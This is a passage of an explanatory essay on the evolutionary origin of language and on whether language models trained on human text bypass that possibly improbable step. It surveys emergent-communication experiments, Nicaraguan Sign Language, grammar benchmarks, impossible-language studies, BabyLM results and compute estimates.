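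Kottur and colleagues found these restrictions by looking at how the agents had avoided compositionality and blocking each method in turn. The result shows that success at communicating doesn't by itself lead to grammar. It is weaker evidence about what led to grammar in our ancestors, because they, unlike the restricted agents, could presumably remember the last question they had been asked.

### Long words for common things

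In human languages, common words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural agents do the same. The speaker had to name 1,000 inputs using messages of up to 30 symbols, and the most common input came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Training took more than a billion games.

The agents communicated almost perfectly, but their messages were nearly all long, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. Even before training, listeners could tell long messages apart more easily, while speakers had no preference for them. Speakers were not penalized for length, so training moved them towards the long messages that suited the listeners. Adding a penalty for length led to shorter messages for common inputs.

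People also fail to develop short words for common meanings in experiments where longer messages take no extra effort. So an experiment with artificial agents can fail to produce such a basic property because the researchers left out something that every animal has, in this case a body that gets tired.

### Handling new combinations without grammar

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the simplest test for compositionality, which is whether agents can refer to a blue square when they have seen other blue things and other squares. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) shows that agents can pass this test without a compositional code.

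In one game, the listener had to reconstruct an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The agents trained on 90 per cent of the possible combinations. When there were many combinations, they handled the remaining 10 per cent almost perfectly. When there were few, they often failed, which suggests that some earlier experiments reported failure because they used too few combinations.

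Chaabouni and colleagues compared this ability with three measures of compositionality. One was topographic similarity. Another, positional disentanglement, measures whether each position in the message gives information about a single attribute:

posdis = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>j</sub> [*I*(*s*<sub>j</sub>; *a*<sub>1</sub>) − *I*(*s*<sub>j</sub>; *a*<sub>2</sub>)] / *H*(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *L* is the message length, *I* is the information that the symbol in position *j* gives about an attribute, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the two attributes that the symbol is most informative about, and *H* is how much the symbol varies. The compositional code in the table of coloured shapes scores 1. The shuffled code scores 0.5, because its first letter gives the shape exactly and its second letter gives no information about either attribute alone. The shuffled code's topographic similarity was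 −0.5, so the two measures can give very different results for the same code.

Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant link between any of the measures of compositionality and success with new combinations. In one setting examined closely, codes that handled more than 98 per cent of new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. Ninety per cent of the codes with high positional disentanglement handled new combinations well. A compositional code was therefore usually enough for success with new combinations, but not necessary.

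Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that non-compositional codes can do as well as compositional ones, or better, depending on the task. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) disputes how general these results are, arguing that compositionality does seem essential if the test data are suitable. Both papers may be right about their own tests, since a world made of independent attributes is much simpler than one where a word like "bad" changes meaning with the noun.

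Compositional codes did have one clear advantage, in that new listeners learned them faster. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the speakers, trained new listeners on their codes, and found correlations as high as 0.87 between compositionality and learning speed. A compositional code may thus arise by luck, or for some unrelated reason, and then survive because new listeners learn it easily. Chaabouni and colleagues compare compositionality to a mutation that spreads once it has appeared.

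Small tasks were still an obvious weakness of the field, so *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of images, the difficulty of the task and the number of agents. Larger populations did not reliably produce codes that worked better on new images, and topographic similarity did not predict which codes would. Even with more agents and more data, the agents did not develop anything like a human language.

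### Passing a code from person to person

If ease of learning favours structure, structure should build up as a code passes through many learners. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) tested this with people. Participants learned an "alien" language for 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. The first participant learned random labels. Each later participant trained on the previous participant's answers for about half of the pictures, then had to label all 27. Participants did not know that the labels came from another participant.

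The researchers ran four chains of ten people each. The languages became much easier to learn, and in some chains people eventually reproduced every label, including those they had never seen. They could do this partly because the languages had shrunk from 27 labels to between two and five. In one chain, everything that moved sideways was "tuge" and everything that spiralled was "poi", whatever its colour.

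Such a language is easy to learn but not very useful. In a second experiment, the researchers removed ambiguous labels before showing them to the next person, to mimic the need to be understood. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words. One chain developed labels with separate parts for colour, shape and movement, with one exception. The participants had only tried to copy what they saw, so the structure came from which patterns survived when each person saw only part of the language and remembered it imperfectly.

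This is good evidence for the cultural theories of grammar, at least for simple combinations. However, all the participants were adults who already spoke a language with words for colours and shapes, which may have made compositional labels easier for them to remember. The earlier computer models avoid this problem because their learners have no previous language, but their learning rules are simpler than people's.

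### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. Many used home signs, which are gestures that a deaf child develops with a hearing family. A school in Managua enrolled 25 deaf students in 1977 and 100 in 1979, and by 1983 it and a new vocational school had more than 400. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. On the buses and in the school grounds, the children signed to each other and gradually developed a shared language.

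Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, asked whether the grammar came from the older, more experienced signers or from the children. They had 24 signers watch a two-minute cartoon and retell it. In many sign languages, making two signs towards the same place shows that they concern the same person, so "see" and "pay" made to the left can mean that one man was both seen and paid. Signers who had joined the signing community by 1983 used this device 0.63 times per verb, and those who joined later used it 0.88 times. The increase came from people in the later group who had joined by the age of ten. Those who were older when they joined used it no more often than the first group.

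The younger signers had therefore picked up something that the people they learned from did less consistently. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) found a similar change in how people describe movement. When Nicaraguans who can hear talk about something rolling downhill, they make a single gesture that shows the rolling and the descent at once. The study compared their gestures with the signing of 30 deaf people who had all learned to sign by the age of six.

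| Group | Descriptions with separate signs for manner and direction |
|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 27% |
| Signers who joined in 1984–1993 | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 73% |

Signing the two parts separately makes it less clear that they happened together, but signers can reuse the parts in other sentences. Some also signed "roll, descend, roll", repeating one sign before and after the other to show that the two happened at once. Senghas and colleagues describe how such a unit can go inside a longer expression, which is close to the embedding that the saltational account treats as the core of language.

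Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024), in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, also found that the second group of signers spread meanings over several verbs more often than the first group or home signers did. But older languages often fuse such sequences into single words again, so there may be no universal direction of change towards or away from separate signs.

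Home signers have modern human brains and people to communicate with, yet none has developed a complete language alone. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that their hearing relatives use the home signs only with the deaf person. The children in Managua had a community in which everyone used the signs, and younger children kept joining it.

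So the early stages of grammar took years or decades once people had brains like ours and a community to sign with, and no part of that process looks like a hard step. But these children had inherited brains from ancestors who had used language for at least a hundred thousand years, and they lived among people who wanted to be understood. They could also build on existing gestures. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) traces the facial and body movements that signers use with questions back to gestures of hearing Nicaraguans.

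### Conventions among language models

Since 2025 many researchers have replaced small untrained networks with language models. In May of that year Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported that groups of models settle on shared conventions without a leader. They used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list. In one version, both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. No agent saw what the whole group was doing, yet the group usually settled on one name. The groups also developed a collective preference for certain names when individual agents had none, as *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) summarises.

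*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the language models that agreed on a name did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the simple rule-following agents of the classical game. In one run, six stubborn agents in a group of 24 overturned an established name within 162 interactions. But in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which used choice probabilities taken from four models to simulate larger groups, some groups had not agreed after 100,000 rounds.

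Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned how the game goes from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the group would settle on one choice. A model trained on text about conventions could therefore produce one by following what that text describes. Barrie and Törnberg do not show that the models did this, but nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether they did.

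Choosing one name from a list is also much simpler than inventing a language. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played a signalling game with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The listener chose among four candidates, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The best condition tested at a fixed message size gave both agents a shared table of past successes, and they were right 83 per cent of the time in the last 50 of 200 rounds. Topographic similarity, which measures how far similar objects get similar messages, was almost zero, so the agents had memorised a list. When they could use only their last 20 games, topographic similarity averaged 0.35, but three quarters of the objects shared a message with another object.

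In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a harder task led to much richer codes. One agent sees the symptoms of a sick alien and can treat it. The other has the treatment instructions, which change from round to round, but can't see the alien. They exchange messages, and every character uses up time. With 2,000 characters per round, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept to English and usually succeeded. With 150 characters, they developed codes such as "@L12gA", which meant "play a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left".

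These codes were made of parts that agents could recombine. When the researchers asked agents to encode combinations that had never come up, their partners often decoded them correctly. The researchers also replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. Some asked what a symbol meant, but they asked less often when they could work out the meaning from its parts. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker open model, never developed a code of its own, but it could partly learn one that Sonnet had developed.

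The codes emerged only when the agents could also discuss each round afterwards without a limit on length. They could use that discussion to agree on abbreviations in a language they already shared, and many of the symbols are short for English words, such as "L" for left and "g" for gentle. The first speakers had no shared language in which to explain what a symbol meant. GlossoGen shows how capable agents compress and extend a language, but its agents started with the ability that evolution had to produce.

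This contamination is hard to remove. Hiding the familiar names or using an invented world, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, stops a model from recalling the answer. But the model has already learned from human text that messages have meanings, that the other agent wants to understand them, and that parts can combine. A tiny network that starts from random parameters is therefore a better test for the origin of language than a more capable model trained on human text.

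### The cooperation that researchers supply

Experiments also give untrained agents much of what our ancestors had to evolve, including honest communication, attentive listeners and a set of signals. In the usual signalling game, both players gain whenever the listener is right, so neither benefits from lying. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) reports that adding the partner's reward to each agent's own significantly raised their rate of success. Researchers also provide a channel used only for messages, a fixed set of symbols that are easy to tell apart, and a listener that receives every symbol.

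Agents with the same interests can agree on signals from a random start, and they do so in most runs once the training works properly. This makes the start-up problem look much less serious for cooperative animals that already pay attention to each other. The experiments don't show how often such animals evolve, which is most of the difficulty in Tomasello's account.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because agents may lack a feature of human language only because their task didn't require it. The agents in these games have not developed anything like unlimited embedding, but they don't need it to name one of 64 objects, or even one of 10,000. It would be more useful to an agent that had to report who had lied to whom about the food. Two other failures, the long words for common things and the poor results in small worlds, disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions.

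Even a much more realistic simulation could not show that the chance of language appearing is extremely small. If language failed to appear in 100 independent runs, its chance per run could still be about 3 per cent, and at that rate it would probably appear at least once in a few hundred attempts in nature. If language appeared in all of 20 runs, its chance per run would probably be above 86 per cent. That would be strong evidence that language arises easily under the simulated conditions, but researchers would still have to estimate how often those conditions occur in nature.

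Success would be stronger evidence against language being a hard step if the agents had to produce more of the conditions for it themselves. The agents would compete as well as cooperate, and would sometimes gain from deceiving each other. They would have no ready-made communication channel, only ordinary actions that others could learn to read as signals. New agents would replace old ones, so a code would survive only if newcomers could learn it. If untrained agents regularly developed an open-ended language in such a world, it would be hard to argue that evolution needed extraordinary luck to do the same.

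## How training on human text sidesteps the origin of language

A language model learns to continue text that people have already written, so unlike untrained agents, it doesn't have to invent a language before using one. This is the main reason to doubt that an AI system has to repeat an evolutionary step that may have been improbable. How much of that step a model can skip depends on what it learns from text and on what made language improbable, if anything did.

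### What a model learns by predicting text

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a single number, the loss. For a text of *N* tokens, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing all the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a 90 per cent probability adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it gave 1 per cent adds 4.6. Researchers often report e<sup>*L*</sup>, which they call perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

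Some predictions depend on syntax. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word is quite likely to be "are". A model that relied on the nearest noun would favour "is" and might give "are" a probability of only 2 per cent, for a loss of 3.9. A model that connected the verb with "keys" might give "are" 30 per cent, for a loss of 1.2. Large text collections contain many such sentences, so training strengthens whatever in the network helps find the subject.

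Other predictions depend on facts. Grammar allows thousands of names after "The capital of Australia is", and people write about Sydney more often than about Canberra. The model can predict "Canberra" confidently only if it has stored the fact in some form.

Text also has authors, and what comes next depends on what they think. Suppose a pupil has to work out 7 × 8 + 10 and writes that 7 × 8 is 54. A model that only did the arithmetic correctly would expect the answer 66, but the pupil will probably write 64. The ideal prediction averages over all the authors *a* who might have written the text so far:

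*p*(next | text) = Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*a* | text) × *p*(next | *a*, text)

Developers do not build this calculation into the network, which may only approximate it. But the calculation shows why training rewards a model for tracking what the writer believes and wants, as well as what the people in a story do.

Text is also very compact. The philosopher Rothschild (2024) points out in *Language and Thought* that *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, hardly more than 30 seconds of low-quality video. People who describe a situation in words leave out nearly everything and keep what matters to them. Rothschild argues that this makes it feasible for a computer to learn to reason about almost any subject. If so, models get more from people than words and grammar, because the writers have already decided much of what is worth noticing.

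### Which obstacles text removes

Training on human text lets language models almost completely avoid three of the obstacles that may have made language unlikely to evolve: the start-up problem, the need for cooperation and the need for a rare ecological opening.

A language model doesn't face the start-up problem because it has trillions of words to learn from and readers who already know the language. It is like the younger children at the school in Managua, who joined a community that was already signing, except that the model's language is thousands of years old and has a large written record.

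Early language needed cooperation because too many lies would have made listening pointless. Lies don't harm a language model in training. A false report about food follows the same grammar as a true one, and learning to predict it also teaches the model something about liars. The people who wrote the training text, and their ancestors, had already done the cooperating that kept language useful.

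A model also doesn't need a way of life in which crude language is immediately useful. A half-trained model that produces nonsense is useless, but its makers can keep paying for electricity until it improves.

*The Darwinian mind of the machine*, a 2026 essay by the linguists Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, describes training as a very fast kind of evolution, in which a network adapts to an environment made of human text. Even on that description, the network's environment already contains language, which our ancestors' environment did not.

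The comparison with evolution can also mislead, because mutations are random, whereas gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, calculates which direction to move each one.

Training on human text still requires a learner that can acquire language, which the rare combination of mutations would have supplied in humans. Engineers replace those mutations with gradient descent in a transformer, a general-purpose network in which each position in a text can draw on all earlier positions. Engineers also use transformers for images and protein sequences, and the design contains no rule like Merge. But gradient descent, like natural selection, gets no guidance toward a set of changes that is useless until all of them are in place, so we need to test whether it can find grammar.

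### Grammar in a hundred languages

The usual test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) uses about 121,000 such pairs in 101 languages, all about agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. The table gives the average score of the largest model from each of six families, before any training to follow instructions. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

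| Text in a large web collection | Languages | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish | 98% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 94% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 83% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu | 65% |

The models do very well in languages with plenty of text and much worse in those with little. But the low scores don't show that a network needs billions of words to learn agreement. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the test, included small models called Goldfish, each trained on a single language. They scored 99.6 per cent in Faroese, 97.0 per cent in Wolof and 96.9 per cent in Northern Sami, beating much larger models in all three. The large models probably did worse because these languages made up a tiny share of their training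 text.

Agreement is one of the easier parts of grammar for language models. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words such as "ever", which is fine in "Nobody has ever left" but wrong in "Somebody has ever left". Six models averaged 87.5 per cent on these words in Greek, compared with 98.6 per cent on agreement. In Icelandic they averaged 66.7 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent on agreement. One of the six chose the right sentence in only 6 per cent of the Icelandic pairs, while the Goldfish model did so in 91.5 per cent. The Icelandic figures for these words are imprecise because they come from only 47 pairs.

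Models do worse on grammar when asked about it directly. Chen and Jumelet's six models averaged 82 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and 70 per cent when they asked the models which sentence was correct. Gemma 4, the newest Google model in the study, lost only about one point, while Meta's older Llama 3 fell almost to chance.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is a harder version of this task. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, half of them with an error in some feature that English lacks, and 53 models judged whether each sentence had an error. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, or right about two times in three. The models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. But the linguists kept the sentences that were hardest for leading models, so the scores are a poor guide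 to performance on ordinary text. RWS, the company behind the test, also sells language services, so it has some interest in showing that models need expert help.

These results show that gradient descent learns grammar, at least for agreement, in very different kinds of languages. The remaining gaps between languages mostly track the amount of training text, as one would expect if the learner is general and picks up what is specific to each language from the text.

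### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition think children are born with constraints that rule out many conceivable grammars. No known language, for instance, puts a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They took this as a sign that the programs have nothing in common with the human capacity for language.

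*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. The researchers made impossible languages by altering English. One language shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Another used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so all ten-token sentences were reordered in the same way. Others reversed the sentence, or moved the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. The researchers trained small GPT-2 networks (an OpenAI design from 2019) on each language, five times with different random starts, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how well they predicted new sentences. The networks learned the impossible languages less well than English.

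Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the difference was large only for the shuffled languages, which contain either no order to learn or a separate order for each sentence length. Any learner would struggle with those, and the networks learned several others almost as easily as English. The linguist Tim Hunter objects in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) that the study never compared the impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. A fair comparison for "four words after the verb" would be a rule such as "after the whole phrase that follows the verb", since leaving the marker next to the verb is easier than either.

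Two later studies weakened Kallini and colleagues' original result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than its own impossible versions, but some real languages were harder for it than the impossible versions of others. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) tested nine languages with six kinds of alteration, and the real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. The total computing time was about 81 hours at an hour per run, which allows only one run per dataset, so small differences may be noise. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports the original result, but it also used one run per condition.

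Nobody has shown that people can't learn these languages either. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) concedes that linguists often invoked impossible languages without justifying the idea empirically. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. The other side often cites the same experiment, because the language areas of the learners' brains responded differently to the impossible rules, so people may learn such a language the way they would solve a puzzle.

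This dispute matters a great deal for theories of how children learn, but much less for whether AI has to repeat the origin of language. If networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they lack the constraints specific to humans and have learned human languages without them. If they learn real languages more easily, a general learner already has a bias towards human-like languages. Either way, engineers did not have to reproduce a rare combination of mutations.

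### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, held yearly since 2023, tests how much grammar a network can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child gets. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits one track to 10 million words and another to 100 million, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that, on a standard set of 67,000 English minimal pairs, the best model got 81 per cent right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, so the best small models come close to people on grammar in general. Children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

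They do much worse on rare constructions that matter to the debate about innate knowledge. To turn "The boy who is running is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", giving "Is the boy who is running hungry?" Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who running is hungry?", a mistake that children seldom make, though nobody teaches them the rule. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 networks scored 65 per cent on a test of these rare constructions. They did hardly better than guessing on forming questions, even after 50 million words.

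Chomsky calls this gap between what children hear and what they come to know the poverty of the stimulus, and argues that something inborn fills it. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute this argument nor show that inborn grammar is necessary. Which rule a network learns can depend on details of its training. Futrell and Mahowald describe experiments in which older networks learned to move the first "is", but a transformer with a different training objective learned the correct rule from the same data.

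The comparison with children is also rough. Many of these models are trained on their text up to ten times, so a model with 100 million words of text can process a billion words in training. The text is often richer than speech to toddlers. One winning entry took only about a tenth of its words from speech to children. On the other hand, models in the main tracks get only words, while a child also sees what people are pointing at and can ask for things.

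Large models are trained on far more language than a child encounters. Most developers of the leading models don't publish how much text they use, but Qwen 3, a Chinese family of open models from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its developers.

| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Child by the age of five | about 50 million words |
| BabyLM models | 10 or 100 million words, often read several times |
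| Qwen 3 | about 36 trillion tokens, or 12 to 36 trillion words |

The last figure is between 240,000 and 720,000 times what the child hears, assuming one to three tokens per word. At the child's rate of 10 million words a year, hearing it all would take between 1.2 and 3.6 million years.

Most of that text teaches things other than grammar. Models go from chance to about 80 per cent accuracy on English minimal pairs within the first 10 million words, and ten times as much text adds only a few points. The rest teaches rare words and constructions, other languages, and a vast number of facts and ways of writing, which no five-year-old has mastered. But models do need more text than children to learn some constructions, such as questions, and there large amounts of text seem to make up for something that children have and networks lack.

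### Whether models have language or only copy it

Critics conclude that models copy the products of the human language faculty without having the faculty. Mandal and Sengupta (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Beyond Big Data*. Infants hear continuous sound with no reliable gaps between words and have to discover where the words are, whereas a model's text arrives already cut into tokens. Children also go beyond their input, as the deaf children of Nicaragua did when they built a language that nobody had taught them. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a learner that needs many thousands of times more language than a child lacks the inborn biases that make children learn quickly.

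The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He argued that learning in a broad sense is enough, because language models acquired language from examples without built-in grammar, which linguists had said was impossible. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro object that he confuses one child's learning with the evolution of a species. If training corresponds to evolution, a trained network may have developed the kind of starting point that children are born with, so its success doesn't show that children manage without one.

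Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these two. They reject what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only patterns in strings. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. By examining and altering the insides of networks, researchers have found representations of hierarchical structure that affect the output. Futrell and Mahowald think models show that the biases needed to learn language can be softer and more general than Chomsky assumed, more like a tendency to expect related words near each other than a fixed grammar. They don't think models replace linguistic theory or show that nothing is inborn.

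Language models seem to be strong evidence that a general learner can acquire full command of a language from enough text, which many linguists had doubted, but weak evidence about how children do it with so much less.

The critics' main point also supports the bypass argument, because models that learn from the products of the human language faculty don't have to evolve the faculty first. If language means producing and understanding an unlimited range of new messages, it is hard to maintain that models have bypassed nothing because they don't have language. The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that judging models by how well they fit one theory of language is self-serving and unscientific. The Nicaraguan example still shows a real difference, since children without a language made one, while a network without text has nothing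 to learn from.

### What it would cost to replay evolution

Text saves an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10<sup>25</sup>, mostly in insects and other small animals, and imagined simulating a billion years of them in one year. Depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, they arrived at between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (Multiplying their own inputs gives about 10<sup>34</sup> at the lower end, which makes the task harder still.)

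A training run is tiny by comparison. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Spread over a year, this is about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The lowest estimate for replaying evolution is more than a trillion times this rate, and the highest is about 10<sup>25</sup> times. A training run a thousand times larger would still fall short of the lowest estimate by a factor of more than a billion.

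Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste, though. Much of natural selection acts on traits like disease resistance rather than intelligence, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

Language also needs only the last part of the replay. Suppose the simulation began with apes as clever as our ancestors six million years ago, and followed 100,000 individuals with 100 billion neurons each. With simple model neurons that take 1,000 operations per second, running those six million years in one year would take

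10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second

or about nine million times the rate of the training run. This leaves out the cost of simulating the world the apes live in. It also assumes that one replay is enough. If language were so improbable that only one such history in a thousand produced it, engineers would need about a thousand replays on average.

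If the origin of language was an improbable step, repeating evolution would take many times more computation, but training on text would take no more. The computation for a training run looks small partly because it doesn't include the process by which people evolved, learned to speak and wrote the text.

### How much a hard step should lower expectations for AI

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much training on human text matters. Suppose someone estimates, before any fluent machine exists, how likely engineers are to build one within a few decades. The estimate depends on whether language was a hard evolutionary step and, if so, why.

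| Hypothesis | Belief beforehand | Chance of fluent AI without human text | Chance with human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language was not a hard step | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| It was hard because the right living conditions were rare | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| It was hard because workable designs were rare | 10% | 5% | 30% |

The first two rows of the table have the same entry in the last column because a model trained on human text doesn't need the conditions our ancestors lived in. Training on text helps less if very few designs can handle language at all, since engineers still have to find one that can.

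Suppose one person is 10 per cent sure that language was a hard step and another is 90 per cent sure. Both think that living conditions are four times as likely as rare designs to be the reason for a hard step. If machines have no human text to learn from, the first person should put the chance of fluent AI at 56 per cent and the second at 21 per cent. If they do, the figures are 79 per cent and 71 per cent. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 8 because the machines can learn language instead of having to invent it.

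The exception is someone who thinks any hard step must have been a shortage of workable designs, such as the set of neutral mutations in one version of the saltational account. If that person's belief in a hard step rises from 10 to 90 per cent, their estimate should fall from 75 to 35 per cent, even with training on human text.

Bayes' theorem also shows how the existence of fluent models changes beliefs about the origin of language. Multiplying each belief in the table by the corresponding chance of success with text, and rescaling so the results add up to 100 per cent, gives 53 per cent for no hard step, 43 per cent for rare living conditions and 4 per cent for rare designs. The success of language models counts clearly against rare designs, but it lowers the total belief in a hard step only from 50 to 47 per cent. If engineers had built a fluent machine without any human text, the same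 calculation would have lowered it to 22 per cent.

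## Whether models that learned from human text can go beyond it

People learned to speak, farm and do science without an earlier species to teach them, whereas language models learned from what people wrote. A learner can copy a result without having the ability that produced it, as a pianist can play a sonata without being able to compose one. If the improbable step in human evolution gave people the ability to create such things, training on human text may let engineers skip that step only as long as their models stay within what people have already written. This is the best remaining argument that an improbable step in our past could hold back AI.

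### The case that copying is not enough

Some researchers who expect another method to replace language models base their argument on the human brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the brain's hundred trillion or so connections one by one, so genes must mainly supply a way of learning. Our genes also changed fairly little after our line split from that of chimpanzees, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors hadn't needed on the savannah. In these researchers' view, the brain's way of learning made human invention possible, nobody yet knows how it works, and training a network on the inventions doesn't recover it.

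Critics reply that a human brain invents very little by itself. It needs years of care and teaching, and nobody knows of a brilliant person who grew up without human company. Nobody invented language the way a programmer invents an algorithm either. Language probably took many generations to develop, so a fair test of a brain-like program would give it a rich environment and a lot of time. Defenders point to the deaf children in Nicaragua, who built a grammar within years. But home signers have the same kind of brain and haven't built such a grammar alone, so the human way of learning seems to produce a language quickly only in a group.

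Silver and Sutton (2025) make another version of the argument, about data, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They accept that imitating people is enough to reach competence in many skills, but doubt that it can take a program far beyond people, because human text doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet. They want programs to learn mainly from experience, the data a program produces by acting and seeing what happens.

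In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued more bluntly to Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that its parameters stay the same when something unexpected happens in a conversation. Patel suggested that imitation could still give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, and more scalable methods then overtake them.

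Sutton made the case again in 2026 on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), alongside Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their new company. Javed said a scientist changes a field by absorbing what others know, forming new concepts from experience, and planning with those concepts. He thinks current systems completely lack this skill. Both men have a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is specific enough to test.

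In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) agrees that people shape today's models at every stage, by writing the text, choosing the examples and designing the tasks for later training. But Karpathy doubts that animals learn from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already prepared its brain. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, so they give a network its starting point by training it on text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Karpathy compares the result to a ghost made from human documents, though further training might make it more like an animal.

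No animal learns everything for itself, so it is unreasonable to demand that a machine should. This doesn't settle whether text is a good enough starting point for inventing things.

### How much of human invention is inheritance

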